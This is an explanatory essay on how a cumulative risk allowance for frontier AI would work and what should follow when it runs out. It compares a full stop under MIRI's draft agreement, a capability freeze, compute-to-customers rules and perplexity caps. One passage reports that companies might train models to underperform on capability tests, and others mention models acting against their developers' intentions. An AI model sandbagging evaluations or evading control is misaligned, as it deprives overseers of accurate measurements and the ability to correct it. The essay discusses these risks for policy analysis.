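# What should happen when a cumulative risk allowance for frontier AI runs out

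## What a cumulative risk allowance is and what running out means

A cumulative risk allowance is a fixed total probability of catastrophe that a society, regulator or developer agrees to accept from frontier AI over a stated period. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Catastrophe means a very large harm, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI systems or an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped someone build. Training, research and everyday use all carry some chance of catastrophe each month. Under an allowance, somebody estimates that chance, adds it to a running total and compares the total with the agreed limit. The allowance runs out when the estimated total reaches the limit.

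Cumulative risk allowances are part of a wider debate about pacing, which means deliberately slowing the arrival of more capable models. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing. Many pacing proposals limit something an auditor can count, usually compute (the chips and electricity that train and run models). A cumulative allowance instead limits the danger itself, which is closer to what people care about but much harder to measure.

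### Thresholds, rates and totals

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Such limits predate AI. In US aviation, for instance, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the developer must add safeguards or halt, such as the ability to give working instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Ability is only a proxy for risk, which also depends on how many malicious people can access the model and how well society has prepared.

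Koessler and colleagues nonetheless recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, because companies can test what a model can do far more reliably than they can estimate the resulting risk. A company would first choose an acceptable level of risk, then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, then work out the level of ability at which risk would exceed the limit. Its routine decisions would depend on testing whether a model has reached that level. Koessler and colleagues think that, until estimates improve, a risk threshold should inform decisions but never be the sole basis of a strict rule. This caution applies to an allowance that triggers an automatic halt, because that is a strict rule based only on estimated risk.

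They also see a benefit in setting a number beforehand, because it stops a company from deciding, after the estimate comes in, that whatever risk it found was acceptable. The drawback is a new incentive to produce low estimates. With a running total, that incentive presumably gets stronger as the remaining allowance shrinks, since a slightly lower estimate then allows weeks of extra work.

Every risk threshold needs a time period. Other industries commonly limit the rate of risk, which aviation regulators measure per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. A cumulative allowance instead limits the total risk, however fast it builds up. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which compares AI with four other safety-critical sectors, reports that US nuclear operators must show that the risk of core damage stays below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. That limit does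 not cap the total risk over time. A hypothetical fleet of 100 reactors, each running exactly at the limit for 50 years, would have about a 39% chance of at least one core-damage accident, even with every operator in compliance throughout.

### How monthly risk adds up

Monthly risk is the probability that a catastrophe begins in a given month, if none has happened before. To get through a year safely, the world has to get through each of the twelve months, so the chances of safety multiply:

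cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

where r₁ is the first month's risk, r₂ the second's, and so on to month n. At a steady 1% a month, the chance of a safe year is 0.99 multiplied by itself twelve times, or 88.6%, which leaves a cumulative risk of 11.4%. Over three years it reaches 30.4%. When the monthly figures are small, adding them up gives nearly the same answer (12% instead of 11.4% for the year), and for risks of a tenth of a percent the difference hardly matters.

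The 1% figure comes from *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the closest anyone has come to proposing an allowance. The paper was written for the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals on advanced AI, and sets out four options for US regulation in August 2026. The fourth is a maximum level of risk, which outside assessors would estimate for each company. The paper's example is that "companies must incur less than 1% existential risk per month", where existential risk means the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Lifland and colleagues call this option their best guess at the ideal regime, but they also say that it needs more preparation than the others and that, because risk assessment is subjective, it is vulnerable to government incompetence or malice. They use 1% as an illustration and do not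 argue for it over 0.5% or 2%.

It is also a ceiling on a rate, and it applies to each company separately. Three companies at the ceiling for one year, with independent risks, would together impose the same 30.4% risk as one company at the ceiling for three years. Using a formal model, the economist Li Gan (2026) writes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a monthly ceiling bounds the probability of catastrophe "only loosely", whereas a cumulative budget would bound it directly. In Gan's scenario, a combined ceiling of roughly 5% a month holds for up to 30 months. That ceiling alone would allow a total risk as high as 77%. Yet the total risk is 8% under one policy that stays within the ceiling, a year of pure safety research followed by development with all spare compute still going to safety.

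Gan's scenario also shows how unevenly an allowance might be used up. Its inputs are pessimistic judgments by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. They put the chance of catastrophe at 75% over an 18-month sprint from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. Risk starts at about half a percent a month and climbs steeply, with three quarters of it falling in the last three months. A total allowance of 1% would last about two months at the initial rate but only about six hours at the final rate. Anyone who designs a rule for an allowance that is used up slowly and steadily is assuming that such a steep rise in risk won't happen or is still far off.

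A fixed total has weaknesses that a ceiling on monthly risk lacks. Past errors carry over, so if an assessor underestimated risk two years ago, the remaining allowance looks too large today. If several companies share one total, a reckless company can use it up for all of them unless someone divides it into shares. The two kinds of limit can also lead to opposite decisions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological development may raise the risk in each period while lowering the risk that a catastrophe ever occurs, partly because society then spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. A regulator who tracked only monthly risk would miss that possibility.

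### Nobody has adopted one

As of December 2026, no government or frontier developer has publicly adopted a cumulative risk allowance. Developers' published policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, link dangerous capabilities to safeguards and in some cases to a halt, but they do not include a running total of risk. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, for example, defines its thresholds by how much a model would help someone carry out a catastrophic scenario. xAI sets numerical limits, but on test scores rather than on the probability of catastrophe. Its models must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). In July 2026 the institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety,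 was still using its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* to advise Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

Researchers have come closer than companies to defining a cumulative allowance. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want regulators to set a risk tolerance through a democratic process, and they observed that no developer had explicitly set one for itself. Their sample tolerance is again a rate, no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) use a formal risk budget, but it covers the expected harm from a single deployed system rather than a society's total exposure to catastrophe. They divide that budget among the system's data, hardware and models.

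The AI Futures Project's later work moved away from risk figures. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies cap the share of compute they use for capabilities research, at 15% in one example, and that an independent auditor verify the accounts. An auditor can count chip-hours, but risk has to be estimated, and assessors disagree widely about its size.

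### A worked example

No real allowance exists, so the figures in this example are invented and are not estimates of actual risk. Suppose a society has set an allowance of 1% for a period that still has years to run, and the running total is 0.95%. Each month adds 0.10%, of which 0.03% comes from models already in use, 0.05% from frontier training and research, and 0.02% from actors outside the rule, such as developers in countries that never agreed to it.

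The remaining balance is 0.05%, which is half of one month's risk. The allowance therefore runs out in about two weeks. Acting before then helps less than one might expect:

| What stops today | Monthly risk that remains | Time until the allowance runs out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.10% | About two weeks |
| Frontier training and research | 0.05% | About one month |
| Training, research and all models in use | 0.02% | About two and a half months |

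Even the regulator's most drastic action only delays the day the allowance runs out, because the regulator cannot control all of the risk. If it ends frontier training and research on that day, the 0.05% a month outside its control continues, and the total reaches about 1.6% a year later.

The split between models in use and frontier work follows a distinction in a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). The paper separates the risk of having a model of a given ability in the world from the risk of advancing to a stronger one. The first builds up month by month, because people have repeated chances to misuse the model and it has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions. The second depends on how much capability increases. A pause removes the risk of advancing for as long as it lasts, but the risk from models already in the world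 keeps building up.

When the allowance runs out, a society has, by its own estimate, accepted as much of this risk as it decided in advance that it would knowingly accept. Running out neither ends the risk nor suddenly raises it, and the day after the total reaches 1% is about as dangerous as the day before. A total of 1% also doesn't mean that a catastrophe is due, because the world has come through the earlier months unharmed and the danger ahead depends on the monthly risk from then on. The total can't fall, since each further month either raises it or leaves it unchanged.

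### What a halting rule has to settle

A risk allowance has no effect unless using it up has consequences. A halting rule sets those consequences and has four parts. The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here a running total of 1% as estimated by a named assessor. The restricted activity is whatever must stop, which could be only new training runs or could also include models that people use every day. The decision-maker is the person or body with authority to order the halt. The restart condition is what must be true before work resumes. Without a restart condition, a halt becomes either an indefinite ban or a pause that ends whenever pressure builds.

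*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a single US project to build artificial general intelligence, with similar parts: risk thresholds beyond which development must halt, a board with binding legal authority, and a requirement for safety cases before each new stage. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given use. The 166 experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments alone should choose the numbers for such thresholds.

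People already disagree about pausing without any allowance in place. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, favours pausing AI research and development as soon as possible to make time for an international deal. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants development to go more slowly: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that risk prevention needs time to keep up with capabilities. But Amodei has also called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", in a later essay that Lifland quotes. An exhausted allowance would force the issue, and there are five main positions on what should follow:

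- Under a full stop, frontier training, capability research and new frontier deployments all end.
- Under a capability freeze, nobody may go beyond the present level of capability, but work at or below that level continues.
- A third position permits only net-risk-reducing activity, meaning work that lowers total expected risk even after its own risk is counted.
- Under earning back, developers regain permission to take risk by demonstrating safety gains.
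- Opponents of an automatic halt would have exhaustion prompt a fresh decision, with the benefits of continuing and the dangers of stopping weighed at the time.

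## The case for a full stop

A full stop follows from treating the allowance as a limit. If a society decides that 1% is the most risk it will accept, and the running total reaches 1%, then any further frontier work exceeds that limit, even a training run that adds very little risk. A regulator could approve a project only if it were sure that the project carried no risk, and nobody can be sure of that about a model that doesn't exist yet.

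The most detailed plan for a full stop comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that now concentrates on AI policy and public communication. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start from an estimate, which they attribute to many experts, of around a 10% chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction. They consider that risk unacceptable, and note that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. Their plan doesn't include a risk allowance, and their reasoning implies that any sensible one has already been used up.

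The draft limits the number of computing operations used in training, which inspectors can count. Its drafters would prefer to limit training according to what the resulting model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before the training is done. Unauthorised training above the limits automatically counts as an attempt to build superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), so inspectors don't have to argue about motives.

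Scher and colleagues also argue against waiting to halt development. Once a developer has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or one that can do much of the work of AI research, governments have to control use as well as training. That takes much more invasive monitoring. By this reasoning, an allowance large enough to last until such a model exists would trigger the halt too late.

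### What MIRI's agreement would ban

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries would join. A technical body would coordinate inspections and update the limits, and either power could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will to adopt such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

The central limits apply to training compute, which the agreement measures by the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

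| Operations | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. GPT-4 was the first of about 30 models to pass 10²⁵, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a shorter guide to the agreement. The limit for a new model is therefore less than a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. Scher and colleagues set it low partly to leave a margin for better algorithms, which produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. The stricter limit on existing models addresses those that anyone can already download.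 Although governments can't stop people from running these models, they can prevent large-scale retraining.

The developer would submit its code, its data and a compute estimate before a run that needs approval. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. If the model showed worrying abilities, the technical body could pause the run.

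Inspectors can't enforce any of this without knowing where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Owners would keep their chips, but would have to switch them off if inspectors couldn't verify what the chips were being used for. The threshold is 16 because that many H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

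The plan is weakest against larger hidden clusters. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find clusters of around 10,000 chips, but are unsure about clusters of 1,000. By the same calculation, 1,000 H100s could complete a banned run in under two weeks. The plan therefore also relies on sales records, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

### Why the agreement restricts research as well

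A limit on compute becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 chips could train it in a week without anyone's approval. Some advances outpace this trend. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven on its own.

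The agreement would therefore restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips or ways of making them. Officials would classify this research as either banned or controlled, and monitor the controlled work. To check compliance, they could interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make the task conceivable.

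The research rules weaken the claim that a ban is simple to check. Counting operations in a declared data centre takes little judgement, but officials would need a great deal of it to decide whether an algorithm paper would "significantly increase" general capability. They would also have to decide which techniques to approve and which projects to exempt. A full stop still involves fewer such decisions than a rule that weighs the risk of every frontier project, because the largest runs need no individual assessment unless someone applies for an exemption.

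### What it would leave alone

The agreement is much narrower than a ban on AI. People could keep using existing services such as ChatGPT, and companies could still build specialised systems for medical diagnosis, drug discovery, self-driving cars and industrial automation. Small training runs would need no permission. The technical body could exempt safety evaluations and other work it considered safe, even above the 10²⁴ limit.

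The draft also contains no general ban on releasing a model that a company finished training before the agreement took effect, so it falls short of a full stop in that respect. An earlier MIRI research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), goes further and describes a worldwide halt to both the development and the deployment of frontier AI, though it would allow systems that pose minimal risk.

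Leaving existing models in use made more sense when MIRI wrote the draft. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models weren't obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. Models now do a growing share of AI research, so a halt now would leave many capable models doing that research on permitted chips. Inspectors would have to check what those models were doing, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one.

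### How much risk a full stop removes

In the worked example, a full stop halves the monthly risk to 0.05%, with 0.03% from models already in use and 0.02% from actors outside the rule. If those figures stay constant, the total risk after a year is about 1.6%, compared with 2.2% if all work continues. After ten years it reaches 6.8%, the same level it would reach after five years without the stop.

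So a full stop slows the overrun without ending it. This weakens the argument that a stop is needed because exceeding the limit is never acceptable, since the limit is exceeded under a stop too. A better defence is that a full stop removes the part of the risk most likely to grow. If new models are more dangerous than old ones, the monthly risk from continued frontier work will rise, and assuming a constant monthly figure makes continuing look safer than it is. A halt would keep the capability of regulated models roughly where it is.

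The remaining risk might also shrink during a halt. MIRI wants the agreement to cover every country, which would reduce the 0.02% from outsiders. Safety research could reduce the 0.03% from models in use. In the scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a year of safety research at its usual share of compute cuts the danger of a given model to about 36% of its earlier level. If the 0.03% fell at that rate, existing models would add about 0.35 percentage points in total, however long the halt lasted. Without progress, they would add that much every year. However, Gan's rate concerns loss of control, and better alignment methods would do little to stop a criminal who has already downloaded a model.

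Delaying the halt would add risk. If training and research continued during the 120 days that countries have to bring their chips under inspection, the running total would rise by about 0.4 percentage points. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "off switch" in advance, meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring equipment that a worldwide halt would require. They distinguish an initial pause of months to years, which buys time for negotiation, from a moratorium that could last decades. A society with an allowance would need much of the off switch in place well before the total reached the limit.

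### Safety research without new frontier models

One objection is that a full stop may block the work that would make AI safe. Researchers learn how advanced models fail partly by studying them. Stronger models might also do much of the research themselves, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have had teams working towards automating alignment research, which aims to make systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If that plan works, a stop at the present level would come just before developers built the models most useful for this research.

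Scher and colleagues answer that the plan relies on systems whose trustworthiness is in question. Early human-level systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. The plan works only if the systems are already aligned or developers can get useful work from systems that are not, and they doubt that anyone could be confident of either. They grant that automation might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today, but they call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble."

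Gan's paper on risk ceilings offers a way to estimate how much a developer might gain by waiting for better models before pausing. It compares start dates for a 12-month pause, in which the developer moves its capability research compute to safety, during an 18-month sprint that carries a 75% chance of catastrophe without a pause. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its lessons carry over to later models, pausing at the very beginning is best and cuts the chance to 15%. The best date stays the same even if stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end of the sprint.

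Waiting lowers the risk only if, in addition to that tripling, half of what researchers learn from the first models no longer applies to the last. The best time to start the pause is then about nine months in. The chance of catastrophe is 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause, which is a small gain for nine months of extra progress. But the calculation assumes that at least half of the early knowledge survives. Nobody knows whether the important failures appear only in much stronger models, and if they do, early research could be worth far less.

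Gan's pause also gives safety researchers more freedom than MIRI's agreement does. Much alignment research consists of retraining a model in different ways to see how its behaviour changes. Under the agreement, any such experiment above 10²³ operations on an existing model would need an exemption, and some new methods might count as restricted research because they also improve capability. If officials rarely grant exemptions, the objection is serious. Barnett and Scher also raise the possibility of a single highly secure project continuing under international supervision while everyone else stops. That would answer the objection more fully, but some frontier risk would remain.

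### A sudden jump after the restart

Chip production can continue during a halt in training. If companies keep buying chips, they can resume training with far more compute than before, and capability may then increase suddenly. People in the field call the unused capacity an overhang. The AI Futures Project and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have warned that it could make a pause backfire.

In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, so a developer that pauses for a year returns with four times as much, and its research runs about twice as fast at any given level of capability. If compute kept doubling through a five-year halt, developers would return with about 1,000 times as much, and research would run 32 times as fast. That much growth seems unlikely while frontier training is illegal, but even a fraction of it would leave little time to notice trouble once research resumed.

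However, faster progress after a restart isn't necessarily worse. Gan finds that, even if safety research achieves nothing during a one-year pause, pausing at the start of the 18-month period lowers the chance of catastrophe by nearly five percentage points, because developers then pass more quickly through the dangerous levels of capability. Under the same assumption, a pause that starts after about month 13 raises the chance, because the world spends the extra year with a model that is already dangerous. Both results assume that the danger of advancing depends on how far capability rises, not how fast. If a rapid jump is more dangerous than the same gain made slowly, which is the worry about an overhang, an early pause could also add risk.

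MIRI's agreement has some protection against this overhang. The American and Chinese governments could jointly cap the number of AI chips made each year, allowing for replacements and modest growth. The research restrictions would limit the stock of unused new algorithms, and a monitored international project, rather than competing companies, could manage the restart. These measures would reduce the overhang considerably if governments used them. However, the cap is optional, and companies would want more chips to serve customers with their existing models.

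Growing compute also threatens the halt while it is in force. Gan models two countries that pause together, one about six months behind the other. At the start, a country that cheated would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. After two years it would need less than six months, which leaves the other country little time to respond. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worthwhile for at least one country after about 19 months. Joint safety research extends that to about 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to about 32. These periods are all far shorter than the decades MIRI has in mind, so a cap on chip production seems essential to a long halt.

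### How a halt would end

MIRI's agreement has no expiry date. Its members would review it every three years, but any fundamental change needs the consent of both the United States and China. Either could therefore keep the halt in place, and a critic could reasonably describe the agreement as a permanent ban. Barnett and Scher write that a moratorium might last "years, decades, or centuries". They list "not a complete strategy" among its drawbacks and leave most questions about what should follow it to the future.

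Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over several years, and experts would need to agree that the methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a closely monitored international project to carry the work forward. A public statement from late 2025, cited in the conference version of their paper, similarly requires broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support, before a prohibition on it ends.

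These conditions are still vague, because the agreement doesn't specify how many years of success would be enough or how much agreement among scientists would count as a consensus. Scher and colleagues defend an open-ended halt by arguing that nobody knows how hard alignment is. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce risk substantially, and note that leaders could end a long halt early if it proved unnecessary. A fixed end date would be clearer, but it could arrive before the safety work is finished. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

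An allowance makes the question of restarting more urgent, because the running total can't fall. Suppose a ten-year allowance runs out after three years. Without a separate restart condition, the full stop lasts for the remaining seven years and ends when the new period begins, whether researchers solve the main safety problems in the second year of the stop or not at all. To avoid stopping for too long or restarting too soon, the rule would have to tie the restart to evidence about safety, and its drafters would have to specify that evidence before the stop begins.

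## The case for freezing capabilities at their current level

Under a capability freeze, developers could still retrain a model to remove a flaw, build a cheaper version, offer it to new customers, or run the large alignment experiments that would need an exemption under MIRI's agreement, as long as no model exceeded the current level of capability.

The case for a freeze is that people know more about the risks of present systems than about those of a model that doesn't exist yet. Customers have used present systems at large scale, criminals have tried to misuse them, and researchers have found many of the ways they fail. A freeze would let a society that has used up its allowance keep the benefits of these systems without adding abilities that nobody can describe in advance.

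Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" as models improve, but doesn't know what they will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them. In the same passage, he predicts that stronger models will be harder to audit and more aware of being tested (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A freeze would keep models at a level where developers' checks still partly work.

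The current level is unclear because companies often have stronger models than the ones they sell. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the most advanced system on a progress chart Anthropic published in December 2026 is one the company uses internally and has not released. If the best internal model sets the level, its owner would be allowed to release it and every rival would be allowed to try to match it. If the best public model sets the level, companies would have to stop using stronger systems they already rely on internally. The argument from familiarity favours the public level, since outsiders have had little chance to learn what an internal model does.

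### What a freeze has to cover

The simplest freeze would limit only the size of training runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this is attractive because large runs need scarce chips and energy, which regulators can track, and because for several years the size of a run roughly predicted what the model could do.

The size of a training run is now a poor guide to a model's capabilities. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A ban on runs above 10²⁶ would have allowed all of those. Anthropic compensated for the smaller runs with better algorithms, so a freeze has to restrict algorithmic improvements as well as compute.

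Freezing algorithms may make the first large training runs after the freeze harder to predict. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help little in small runs but a great deal in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a new design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If developers can't run large experiments during the freeze, they can't easily tell which ideas work at scale, so they will have fewer proven improvements when it ends but also less idea of how the untested ones will perform.

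A freeze also has to cover post-training, the work developers do on a model after pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI produced o1, o3 and GPT-5 by applying large amounts of reinforcement learning to existing pretrained models, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) infers from OpenAI's data that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and from models that reason at length before answering, which a freeze on pretraining alone would not have covered.

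### Gains without any new training

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and they normally stay fixed while people use it. Users can still get more out of the same weights by using more compute on each answer. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem on 20% of attempts, and an automatic test can recognise a correct solution. The chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. This improvement takes ten times as much compute but no retraining. The gain is smaller when the attempts all fail for the same reason, or when the answers are hard to check.

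A model can also do more with tools such as a search engine, a place to run code, notes that carry over between sessions, or other copies of itself to check its work. Customers build many of these tools themselves, and neither the developer nor the regulator sees them.

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord distinguishes compute that improves answers for customers from compute that feeds a more complex training programme inside the company. A developer might, for example, let a model work on hard problems for a long time, keep its best solutions and train it to reach them quickly. A freeze on training would block that programme, but customers could still buy as much compute as they liked for each answer.

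A regulator could cap the compute per answer, but customers could get around the cap by splitting a long task into thousands of short requests. It seems more practical to give models good tools and a large compute budget when measuring the frozen level, so that the level already includes most of what users can get out of them. Somebody may still find a much better way to use a frozen model later. The regulator would then have to restrict a model that nobody had altered, or accept capabilities above the frozen level.

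### Three ways to define the level

A regulator could cap a composite benchmark score, require companies to spend all their compute on serving customers, or cap perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. These rules restrict different sources of new ability:

| Source of new ability | Cap on benchmark score | All compute to customers | Cap on perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger training runs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
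| Better algorithms | Yes, once a model uses them | Mostly, by ending experiments | Only those that improve prediction |
| Post-training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tools around a model | Only if the tests include them | No | No |
| More compute per answer | Only if the tests allow it | No | No |

The best-known composite score is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. It uses item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together. A model can therefore get a score without taking every test, according to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. This suits a long freeze, because examiners will have to replace old tests as models master them.

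But the scores are imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, a score of 154, with a plausible range of 151.5 to 158.4. At the frontier's trend of 16.6 points a year, that range spans about five months of progress. Examiners would have trouble telling a model at the frozen level from one a few months ahead.

A single score can also stay constant while a dangerous ability grows, for example if a developer makes a model better at designing viruses and worse at something harmless. Lifland and colleagues suggest focusing the index on risky abilities, such as automating AI research. They also expect some companies to train models to underperform on tests, and think auditors could probably catch this by fine-tuning the model on the relevant tasks and by using AI to review the company's research for signs of such training.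 Setting a separate limit for each dangerous ability would also help, but it would be more complicated than using one number.

### Sending all compute to customers

A regulator can freeze capabilities without measuring them. The first of four options that Lifland and colleagues describe is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. They suggest that the government could require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none to train stronger models. Companies would keep earning revenue from existing models, and any chips they couldn't use for customers would sit idle.

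Letting companies use their compute only to serve customers would be a drastic change. In a sample disclosure that Larsen and Dean use to illustrate their audits, a company uses 19% of its compute to serve customers and 64% for capabilities research. That company would have to increase the compute it uses to serve customers about fivefold or leave most of its chips idle. Under a literal 100% rule, it would also have to switch off the classifiers that screen for misuse, which use 4% of its compute, unless they counted as part of serving customers.

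Lifland and colleagues describe several loopholes. A company could generate training data before the rule takes effect and save it for later. Staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, which would give customers more reasoning for the same compute. A friendly outside firm could buy access, have the model produce and grade practice problems, and sell the results back. Lifland and colleagues would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check that the customers were real, and whistleblowers could report violations.

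The rule is easier to check than a benchmark score because it depends on where compute goes, not on what a model can do. But it fits the usual idea of a freeze poorly, since it blocks retraining at the present level, even to fix a dangerous flaw, yet lets a customer use the model for AI research. Lifland and colleagues would like to reserve some compute for safety work, but note that regulators would struggle to tell that work apart from capabilities research. They call the rule a stopgap, which seems right, because a government could impose it within days of the allowance running out while it prepares a more selective freeze.

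### OpenAI's limits relative to people

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026), they argue that something far beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control, even if it were perfectly aligned. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable.

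Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the post doesn't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The short commentary *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

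That is fair to the post by itself, since a limit has no effect without a number. Pachocki's earlier essay, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), is more concrete. It proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One suggested milestone is a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. This provides a condition for lifting the freeze, which neither a benchmark cap nor the customer-serving rule does.

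### How perplexity works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how much probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Suppose it gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability:

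average loss = (0.693 + 1.386 + 2.079) / 3 = 1.386

perplexity = e^1.386 = 4

On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens, which is a perplexity of 4. A better model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would have a lower perplexity, about 2.5. Developers usually report the average loss, also called log-perplexity. Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored about 0.90.

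Perplexity has a practical advantage over benchmarks as the measure for a freeze, because developers can track it during training and could stop a run as it neared the limit. A benchmark cap applies only once there is a model to test, and that model may already be too capable.

Comparing different companies' models is harder. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1/16. The perplexity is 16 if the word is one token but 4 if it is two tokens with probabilities of 1/4 each, even though the prediction is no better. Regulators could fix this by calculating the loss per character on a shared set of texts.

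Cheating is a harder problem to solve. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives some real tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but a company might find a subtler one, or switch to a kind of training for which perplexity means something different.

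### Kaplan's objections

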